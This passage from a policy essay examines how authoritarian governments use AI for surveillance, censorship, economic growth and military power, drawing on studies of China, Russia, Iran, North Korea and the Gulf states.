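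When Beraja and colleagues controlled for firm size and contract value, the police contractors' advantage shrank to about four products, two of them commercial, and was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in the version that used weather to predict unrest. They argue that controlling for contract value removes part of the real effect, because contracts help firms partly by providing money. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the benefit comes from data and how much from money. The commercial count is also rough, because the program that sorted products by intended customer was right only 72 per cent of the time.

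Karpa and colleagues expected surveillance data to affect the AI contest between China and the United States. They argued that censorship and political control hold back original research, but that surveillance supplies training data. China might therefore take the lead if progress depended on larger datasets, while the United States would keep it if progress depended on new ideas.

Since then, the frontier has moved to language models, which learn mostly from text and need enormous amounts of compute. Street video does little to teach a model to write code or prove theorems. Beraja and colleagues also studied facial-recognition firms such as Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision, while China's best-known language models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Baidu is one of the few companies in both businesses. Some engineers may have gained experience on police contracts and later moved to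 the newer firms, but the study ends before the language-model boom, so it cannot establish that police demand produced China's current frontier models.

### When fear spoils the data

A ruler who punishes criticism hears less of it. The political scientist Eddie Yang (not the Yang who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*) calls the AI version of this problem the "digital dictator's dilemma". A censorship system has to learn to recognize dissent, but frightened citizens do not write down what they think, so the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn from them.

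Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested the idea. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them for political sensitivity with a model used by a Chinese social media company. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, while training on posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the control of Beijing's censors, improved it significantly. According to Yang's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy also falls as earlier censorship increases, and falls further in a crisis, when a government would most need reliable censorship.

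Censors also have to keep up with people trying to evade them. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, images and video as people post them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and users respond with new puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. Posts from outside China only partly help censors keep up, because people there write about politics in a different style.

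Language models probably weaken Yang's dilemma without removing it. They are trained on text from around the world, so they start with much of the information that Yang had to add from Twitter. They should therefore recognise an unfamiliar criticism of the party more often than a model trained only on Weibo. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and a co-author had already warned that data from democracies could improve AI used for repression. But no model can detect an opinion that nobody has expressed, so a government that wants to know how many citizens secretly oppose it still needs other methods. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run private opinion polls and accept petitions for this reason.

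Yang's result is compatible with *AI-tocracy*. Fear changes what people say much more than it changes their faces, so a camera can recognise a frightened citizen as well as a loyal one. The dilemma therefore limits censorship and the measurement of opinion more than it limits how well police can find people they are already looking for.

### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a risk score above which the police act. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that no threshold is safe for the regime, a problem they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold catches more opponents but also many harmless people, who may become angry enough to oppose the government, while a high one spares the harmless but misses opponents.

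The problem is worst when real opponents are rare. Suppose the police scan one million people, of whom ten are real threats, and their system classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of harmless people correctly. It flags

0.99 × 10 = 9.9 threats and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless people.

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a threat. Police who question everyone flagged waste most of their effort and alienate thousands of people, but if they ignore the alerts, the money spent on the system is wasted.

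Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which is too strong. More computing power cannot make opponents more common, but a better system can make fewer mistakes:

| Accuracy for both groups | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 99.9% | 9.99 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
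| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

The police could run a second check. If it were 99 per cent accurate and its errors were independent of the first system's, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and still catch 9.8 of the ten threats. Real checks would do worse, because a night-shift worker whose movements trigger one system will probably trigger another. Police who know of only a handful of real plotters also have too few cases to measure how many they are missing.

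Two of Anastasopoulos and Lian's other arguments would apply even to a very accurate system. The first is that people change their behaviour once they learn what the police look for, leaving phones at home or moving to private conversations, so older data becomes less useful for predicting what they will do. The second is that officials change the numbers. A local leader has a reason to hide incidents if promotion depends on calm, or to exaggerate them if superiors demand vigilance.

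Whether false alarms deter a regime depends partly on who is flagged. The Uyghur minority in Xinjiang has almost no power to retaliate. According to a leaked police bulletin from 2017, a data system there flagged more than 24,000 people as suspicious in one week, and the authorities sent over 15,000 of them to what the bulletin called education and training. A government that regards an entire group as suspect may not consider any of these flags errors. The dilemma is more serious when the system flags members of the majority or people whose cooperation the state needs.

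#### China's health codes

China's pandemic controls made a simple threshold system part of almost everyone's daily life. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and the colour could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that some people received red codes and went into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank depositors from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Depositors protested anyway that July, and the protest ended in violence.

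In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the Covid lockdowns, and some also made political demands. On 7 December the government sharply eased its restrictions, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash": a government tightens control until people resist, then suddenly loosens it.

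The case is good evidence that monitoring can't prevent a protest when very many people share a grievance. It is weaker evidence about predictive AI, because the codes tracked exposure to disease, not political risk, and Henan officials misused a working system rather than misreading a faulty one. People were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, and the economic strain would have pushed Beijing to relax them even if every code had been correct.

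Anastasopoulos and Lian note that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but much less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions of people. The arrests after the protests fit this distinction, since a government may fail to foresee a protest but still punish those who took part. The fear of punishment may then keep some people at home next time.

### Someone still has to make the arrest

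Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026) that even a perfect list of opponents does nothing until somebody acts on it. Police, soldiers and officials can work slowly, disobey or change sides, and better surveillance does not by itself make them obey. Delivery companies use the term "last mile" for the final stretch to the customer's door, which is often the hardest part.

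AI surveillance did not prevent Iran's January 2026 uprising. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rules, and that in January millions joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

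Iran's cameras did not stop the uprising, and the regime's survival depended on people who were willing to shoot. The use of foreign fighters, who had fewer ties to the crowds than Iranian conscripts did, suggests why obedience matters so much. But Iran's case is evidence about only one kind of AI surveillance, a system that detects uncovered hair and is not built to predict a revolt. Sanctions have also limited what Iran can buy. Nobody can tell whether the crowds would have been larger without the cameras.

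AI could also help a ruler deal with disobedient subordinates. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators who fear capable subordinates often promote loyal mediocrities, and govern badly as a result. They can use AI to watch subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on an informant. They can also use it to replace some subordinates, though replacing soldiers raises separate military questions.

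Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI to find officials who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate, unless new laws protect those officials. If so, surveillance would reduce the last-mile problem rather than be limited by it. Monitoring officials may be the use of AI that matters most to a ruler's survival, since insiders are usually a greater danger than crowds. However, the officials being monitored can still falsify the records, and the ruler must trust whoever operates the system.

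*AI-tocracy* contains a small piece of evidence that facial recognition reduced Chinese police departments' need for officers without eliminating it. A year after buying the technology, departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

### Whether control requires frontier AI

The police studied in *AI-tocracy* bought their systems between 2013 and 2019, before modern chatbots existed. Facial recognition needs cameras, local data and a specialised model, none of which requires a state to lead the world in general-purpose AI. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lists face-recognition networks, automatic removal of social media posts and crime-prediction dashboards as the main tools of this kind. Earlier forms of machine learning can run all three.

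Russia uses such tools to suppress protest, even though its language models are well behind the frontier. A 2023 article in a series with the Human Rights Foundation describes a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases in which cameras and facial recognition had helped the police arrest hundreds of people. The authorities first used the technology to find people who had joined protests, but after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they began using it to stop known protesters on their way to demonstrations. This preventive policing largely avoids the calibration dilemma, because the police already know whom they are looking for.

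Falling prices matter more than record-breaking models to most governments that want AI for surveillance and repression. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that cheaper AI has put tools once limited to a few repressive states within reach of much weaker ones. Their global average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. We can't tell from the score how much of the rise AI caused, because it also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation. The score rose in some democracies too.

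Governments that lack surveillance technology can buy it. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, describes a growing trade and sees the suppression of protest as the main danger. Kerley (2025), in *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, reports that other countries are adopting China's methods of digital control. This trade gives buyers an alternative to racing. It also brings China revenue and influence, and gives the state a commercial reason to support the companies that the police helped to grow.

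#### Language models in censorship and policing

Language models can classify messages by meaning, while older filters mostly matched forbidden words. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, prepared so that a language model could flag sensitive posts on subjects such as police corruption, rural poverty and Taiwan. A month earlier, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool that monitored foreign social media for protests against China. The tool appeared to run on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

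*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on frontier companies to stop repressive governments from misusing American AI against people in other countries. Such misuse suggests that a government can get much of what it wants from someone else's model, through an ordinary account or a free download. A security service might still prefer a domestic model, because OpenAI can see what its users ask and close their accounts, but can do neither when a model runs on the service's own computers.

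Some surveillance tasks could benefit from much stronger models. China's ethnic unity law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbids parents from teaching their children ideas that harm ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce rules that reach so far into private life. This is a forecast rather than evidence of actual enforcement. If the state tried to monitor conversations in minority languages, a model that understood Uyghur or Tibetan well would make fewer mistakes than today's models, and agents that could investigate each alert would take over some of the work that now overwhelms human analysts.

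A security service might therefore pay for better models but would have less reason to want the most powerful ones. It needs to process millions of messages a day, so a cheap model that is good enough is often worth more than an expensive one that is slightly better. If its model is six months behind America's best, the American model's existence doesn't make it any worse at processing Weibo posts. More capable chatbots can also produce statements that the censors forbid, which gives the police a reason to be cautious about frontier models.

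In surveillance, the closest thing to a race is between the police and the public. If citizens can use strong AI to disguise their messages or find gaps in surveillance, the police will need AI that can keep up with them. Foreign progress could then matter indirectly, because dissidents in Chengdu could use a powerful open-weight model released in California. The Chinese government could respond by building better tools or by drawing on its long experience of blocking to restrict access to the model.

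*AI-tocracy* traces demand for AI to prefectural police forces responding to local unrest. Those forces did not decide whether China should pursue artificial general intelligence. National leaders might support frontier research because they hope it will strengthen control, but the study does not test that, and the leaders also have economic and military reasons to fund it.

An American pause would do little to reduce the demand for surveillance, since Chinese police would face the same protests as before. A cap on the largest training runs would also hardly affect them if they could keep using existing models. Limits on chips or data centres would hinder them more, because reading a whole country's messages takes a great deal of compute even if a small model processes each message.

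## Economic growth as a reason to join

Economic growth can prevent some of the discontent that surveillance helps a ruler contain. Without a mandate from voters, many authoritarian governments point to rising incomes to justify their rule. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy. China's government promises another chapter in "the miracles of rapid economic growth and long-term social stability" in its current five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

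Growth also helps rulers keep the loyalty of the generals, officials and business owners they depend on, who expect salaries, posts and contracts in return. In a growing economy, a ruler can give one group more without taking from another, as would be necessary in a stagnant one. Indonesia's President Suharto had ruled for three decades when a financial crisis wrecked the economy, and he resigned in May 1998. Few rulers would choose to risk their support in such a crisis, although growth is not indispensable. North Korea's ruling family survived a famine in the 1990s.

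AI appeals most to a government whose older sources of growth are running out. According to the plan, China's economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1 per cent, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1 per cent. The government wants productivity to keep growing faster than the economy until 2030. AI looks like a way to achieve this without reforms such as independent courts or more freedom for private firms, which might also raise productivity but would loosen the party's control.

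The government also admits that China produces more than its people and firms want to buy. AI is a poor remedy for this weakness because it adds to supply, but adds to demand only if households earn and spend more. Job losses would tend to reduce both their income and their spending.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the country's first national AI plan, which called for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, treats later policy as a continuation of that plan. However, the newer targets mostly concern the use of AI rather than the size of the industry.

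In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which instruct every ministry and local government on the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They call for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035. The penetration measure is loose because the State Council's list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones and wearables. China could therefore get close to 90 per cent through ordinary phone upgrades, even if nobody became more productive.

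Under the five-year plan adopted in March 2026, China's government wants the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

The state has several ways to pay for all this:

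- A new national venture capital fund of $138 billion has robotics as a key target, as Chan told Congress.
- State-controlled banks are lending more to technology firms, and Paul Triolo writes in the forum that some aim to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent.
- Government buyers favour Chinese products. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic bids as if they were 20 per cent cheaper.
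- Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese processors.

Charles Sun, who describes the last two measures in the forum, argues that the state makes its preferred options the cheapest for firms rather than telling them which models to build. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final because firms needed that compatibility to win large public contracts.

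### What local officials gain

Provincial and city governments carry out much of this policy, so its results depend on what their leaders gain from it. The plan makes particular officials responsible for binding targets, such as those for air quality and grain capacity. Its target for digital industries is only "anticipatory", which means that officials should create favourable conditions for meeting it, so on paper a mayor is less directly accountable for AI than for air quality.

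Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering power supply or demand. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap mainly to agencies and state firms running their own small installations instead of sharing large ones. The new plan gives the central government more control over where data centres go.

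Scholars disagree about what earns a Chinese official promotion. One long-standing theory is that local leaders compete for promotion by producing growth. VoxChina's *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism* applies this theory to investment between cities. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage*, examined provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that having worked with central leaders improved their chances of promotion, but economic performance did not.

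AI projects make sense for an ambitious official under either theory, because a data centre both raises recorded investment and shows loyalty to a cause that Xi Jinping has adopted. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to declare their support after Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, a ritual known as *biaotai*. Officials seeking promotion in either way have little reason to find out whether the AI is useful.

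### Adoption or the frontier

Chan interprets China's policy as prioritizing AI adoption over the development of general intelligence. Another interpretation is that China is also trying to reach the frontier, and talks about using AI in factories and hospitals partly because it lacks the chips to do more.

Official documents mostly support the adoption reading. The AI Plus targets concern the use of AI. The five-year plan has one short reference to "exploring pathways towards general AI", and Johanna Costigan points out in the forum that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention general AI. The Chinese phrase for "general AI" can also mean AI with many uses rather than a machine that equals a human mind.

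Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence. The government also promises in the plan to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These studies suggest an interest in more than applications such as hospital chatbots, which have little need for a single enormous cluster, though economies of scale could also explain them.

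DeepSeek provides the best evidence for the frontier reading. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors this spring that general intelligence remained the goal. In July, *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) relayed a Chinese report that the company was prioritizing its work in that order. Founders say such things to raise money, but investors who wanted quick returns from factory software would be unlikely to choose a company that put research ahead of products.

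DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June at over $7 billion, led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). It suspended a second round in July, after leaked remarks by its founder, Liang, about the company's reliance on Nvidia chips and how far China was behind the frontier spread online (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). By October it had raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

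State investment in a company with these aims suggests that the government cares about more than AI adoption. It does not prove that Beijing has made general intelligence a national goal, because state funds also buy shares to make a profit or to gain influence over an important company.

Alibaba's case is more mixed. According to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026), it is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, whereas Chinese developers have usually trained on foreign chips. The division that holds its model laboratory and chatbot lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of 4.4 billion, but part of that loss is the cost of answering users' questions. Most of Alibaba's data centre spending supports a cloud business that profits from AI adoption by outside customers, including carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms. Revenue from those outside customers rose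 by 64 per cent in a year.

The readings conflict less when the government and the companies are considered separately. Beijing's targets, subsidies and procurement rules mainly promote the adoption of AI. The leading laboratories try to build frontier models as far as their chips allow, and in 2026 state investors began investing heavily in one of them. DeepSeek prioritized general intelligence when its shortage of money eased, which suggests that scarcity partly explains China's apparently modest ambitions, at least at that company. If the shortage of chips eased as well, more Chinese firms would probably do the same.

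### What the two countries spend

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned as of January. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Third-quarter figures can be compared directly, with yuan converted at about seven to the dollar.

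| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together | Over $210 billion |
| Tencent | 65.1 billion yuan (about $9 billion) |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan (about $7 billion) |

The four American companies spent about 13 times as much as the two Chinese ones. This ratio exaggerates the national gap because it omits ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026: the same four, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If the two totals count spending in the same way, at most $237 billion remains for Oracle and the Chinese firms. Even if Oracle spent nothing, the four American companies would outspend the four Chinese ones by three to one.

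State funding does not close the gap. China's entire $138 billion venture fund, which will also support other technologies, equals about two-thirds of what the four American companies spent in that quarter. DeepSeek's October funding round equals about a week of their spending.

Chinese companies are nevertheless straining to invest. Alibaba's capital spending in the second and third quarters of 2026 came to 118 billion yuan, nearly a third of what it planned to spend over three years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In the third quarter, the company paid out 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in, and its chief executive does not expect it to take in more than it pays out until late 2028. He also said that Alibaba might cut its long-term goals for computing capacity. *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (凤凰网财经, 2026) links that warning to the chip rule that Washington announced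 on 16 November.

### The Gulf's exchange of energy for chips

The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy, empty land and huge state investment funds, but few engineers and no chip industry. Their rulers need new income. Oil supplied about three-fifths of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024, and it pays for the public jobs and subsidies that the monarchy depends on for its citizens' support. The Emirates are less dependent on oil, but most of their workers are foreigners, so AI could let the economy grow with fewer new foreign workers.

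The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. G42 once had close ties to Chinese suppliers, but it agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Under preliminary terms that news agencies reported at the time, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the Emirates. In return, the Emirates promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

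Saudi Arabia started later. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched a state AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and Humain announced a first purchase of 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and later raised the figure to almost $1 trillion. Humain's chief executive has said that the company will not buy from Huawei.

The United States has released the chips in stages. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of its yearly share under the preliminary terms.

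These deals leave both monarchies dependent on the United States for as long as they want up-to-date chips. Chips lose their value within several years, so a state that has filled a data centre must soon ask for another licence. American companies will also run much of the equipment, and the November licensing rule on chips rented to Chinese firms makes it harder for Gulf operators to serve both American and Chinese customers. Open-weight models give the monarchies some freedom in software, but they have no equivalent for the best chips. The Saudi state oil company said in 2025 that it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre.

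Selling electricity to data centres will not replace oil revenue. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would bring in about $440 million at five cents each. Saudi Arabia exported roughly six million barrels of crude a day in 2025, worth about $420 million at $70 a barrel, so a year of power sales to the site would bring in about as much as one day of crude exports. To earn large sums from AI, the monarchies must own part of the business. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, which give a royal family a financial interest in American companies staying ahead. The Gulf states have joined the AI economy by hosting data centres and owning shares in American companies, and they have no need to race against the United States.

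### Joining without leading

An economy can gain a great deal from AI invented elsewhere. A hospital that uses AI to read scans faster gets the same benefit whether the software comes from California or Hangzhou. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created, while most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

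By a rough calculation, growth alone would not justify what China would have to spend to catch up. Suppose that AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, and that Chinese firms get each improvement six months after American ones. China's output would then always be about 0.5 per cent lower than without the lag. China's economy produces about 140 trillion yuan ($20 trillion) a year, so the lag would cost about $100 billion a year. It may cost less, because many firms take longer than six months to change how they work. To match the four American companies' spending, China's big firms would have to spend at least $480 billion a year more than they do now, even on the highest estimate of their spending. Beijing would do better to accept the lag and spend the money on helping firms use the models they have.

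If AI instead added five percentage points a year to growth, the same lag would cost China $500 billion, and trying to match the United States would begin to pay. This calculation leaves out the revenue from extra data centres, which strengthens the case for catching up, and China's difficulty in buying the chips at any price, which weakens it.

A serious objection to this is that the leader in AI may keep far more than 2 per cent. AI revenue is already concentrated in a few American companies. A leader could also refuse to sell its best models abroad and use them to design drugs, chips and materials before anyone else. And if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, a six-month lead could widen every year, leaving followers further behind in income as well as technology.

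Cheap open-weight models weaken the first part of the objection, because they make it hard to charge high prices for anything but the newest systems. They do little to weaken the third, because a follower can adopt last year's model but not discoveries that the leader keeps to itself. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, ordinary growth gives a low winner's advantage, W, because a country that loses safely still gets most of the benefits. Self-improving AI would raise W. A government that wants growth therefore has good reason to take part in AI, but has reason to race only if it expects the leader's gains to compound and stay out of its reach.

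## Military power as a reason to join

A government may tolerate slightly slower growth than a rival's, but a rival with a stronger army can take what it wants by force. This produces the security dilemma in its original, military form. One state arms to protect itself, and others arm in response because they cannot be sure that it will never attack. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

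Military AI often can't be classed as either offensive or defensive. China's armed forces want software that can pick out submarines from the ocean's background noise. Beijing can see this as coastal defence, while Washington sees a danger to the submarines it would rely on if China invaded Taiwan. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises the United States to respond with deception and better ways of evading Chinese sensors. If it did, China would have reason to order better sensors.

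A rival's military AI is also hard to assess. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show how good a targeting program is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that rivals may therefore disagree about which of them is stronger, and that both could go to war expecting to win.

The 2026 war in Iran gave other governments a reason to worry about military AI. According to Remler, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models to help with targeting and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Outsiders do not know how many they would have struck without AI. In March, China Daily (2026) reported Chinese opposition to any country using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". American officials also watch China's progress in AI. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese language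 models had narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024.

### What China's military wants from AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation as a move from machines to networks and then to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI analyses huge amounts of data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA's doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and command posts that its forces need to work together. AI would help the PLA find those weak points.

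Xi Jinping told the 2022 party congress to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", a phrase that People's Navy (2024), a Chinese naval newspaper, later explained. The army gave drones, robotic ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft the most prominent place at a September 2025 parade, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Part of the appeal is that a new kind of warfare might make America's lead in older kinds less valuable. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, as saying this was a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

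Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for algorithms to calculate satellite orbits, or for a library of fake video and audio built from material in at least ten languages. Most had small budgets, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and could not see classified purchases or learn which products worked, so the requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

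CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI contract awards in the same two years, shared among 1,560 organisations. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the military still lead, but Remler, using the same data, finds that 70 per cent of the winners were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020, about half a per cent. The later count averages roughly 1,400 awards a year, four times as many. However, the studies gathered and classified records differently, so the true growth could be much smaller.

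The PLA also uses models that commercial laboratories built for other customers. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in the six months to October 2025. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to use DeepSeek's models for translation, controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles and training in cyberattacks.

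These projects can be small enough that even a country short of compute could easily supply the chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to study radar and infrared signatures with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model of 32 billion. By comparison, Zhipu's GLM-5, a Chinese flagship model released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls still hamper the PLA, because commercial laboratories make China's best models and the PLA adopts them. This is plausible for future models, but controls cannot take back open-weight models that the PLA has already downloaded, and many of its tasks may not need better ones. The PLA has an interest in strong domestic laboratories, but it does not need them to be ahead of America's.

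Several obstacles to military use have little to do with the quality of the model. Remler points out that large models are too slow and power-hungry for most weapons and work poorly under jamming or with damaged sensors. For now they are more useful to analysts and planners at headquarters. Smaller models may bring some of the same abilities to drones and vehicles, but officers will still have to learn when to trust them.

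### Russia's war and its missing chips

Russia needs battlefield AI more urgently than China does. Near the front in Ukraine, jamming often makes satellite navigation unusable. According to the London research institute IISS (2026), Russia fitted its drones with antennas that filter out interference, at first using Iranian modules. Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so drones that can recognise a target and steer themselves over the last stretch are valuable to both the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

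In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could find and choose targets by itself. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that civilian firms use in robots. Such a drone does not need a frontier model. Its parts are hard to block with sanctions because companies around the world buy them for a few hundred dollars each and a smuggler can carry dozens in a suitcase. Sanctions are more effective at keeping out the thousands of scarcer chips that a frontier model needs.

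Russia was once closer to the leading group. In June 2022 the Russian internet company Yandex released YaLM, a language model with 100 billion parameters, then among the largest that anyone could download. Yandex had trained it on 800 Nvidia A100 chips. Two years later the American company xAI was training models on 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia, which could not make a substitute.

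In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the total, had left the country and not returned. Those who stayed worked in an economy where the war took priority and the central bank's interest rate reached 21 per cent in 2024. Russia would probably have fallen behind even in peacetime, since its economy is about a tenth the size of China's and its technology companies were never rich by American standards, but the invasion of Ukraine made the decline faster and harder to reverse.

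Russia competes hard in the military uses of AI but depends on others for much of the underlying technology. The government did not stay out of frontier AI on principle, and at the end of 2024 Vladimir Putin told officials and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat model, to work with China on AI.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea have less money and fewer chips than Russia, so they look for cheap military AI. Iran's Shahed attack drones cost far less than the missiles that defenders often fire at them. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers did. North Korea has tested drones said to use AI, but cybercrime brings its government more obvious benefits. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies,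 which earned money for the regime.

Hackers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't have accounts that an AI company can close. Remler expects Russia, Iran and North Korea to benefit from Chinese open-weight models, partly because the models have weak safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Soldiers who might disobey

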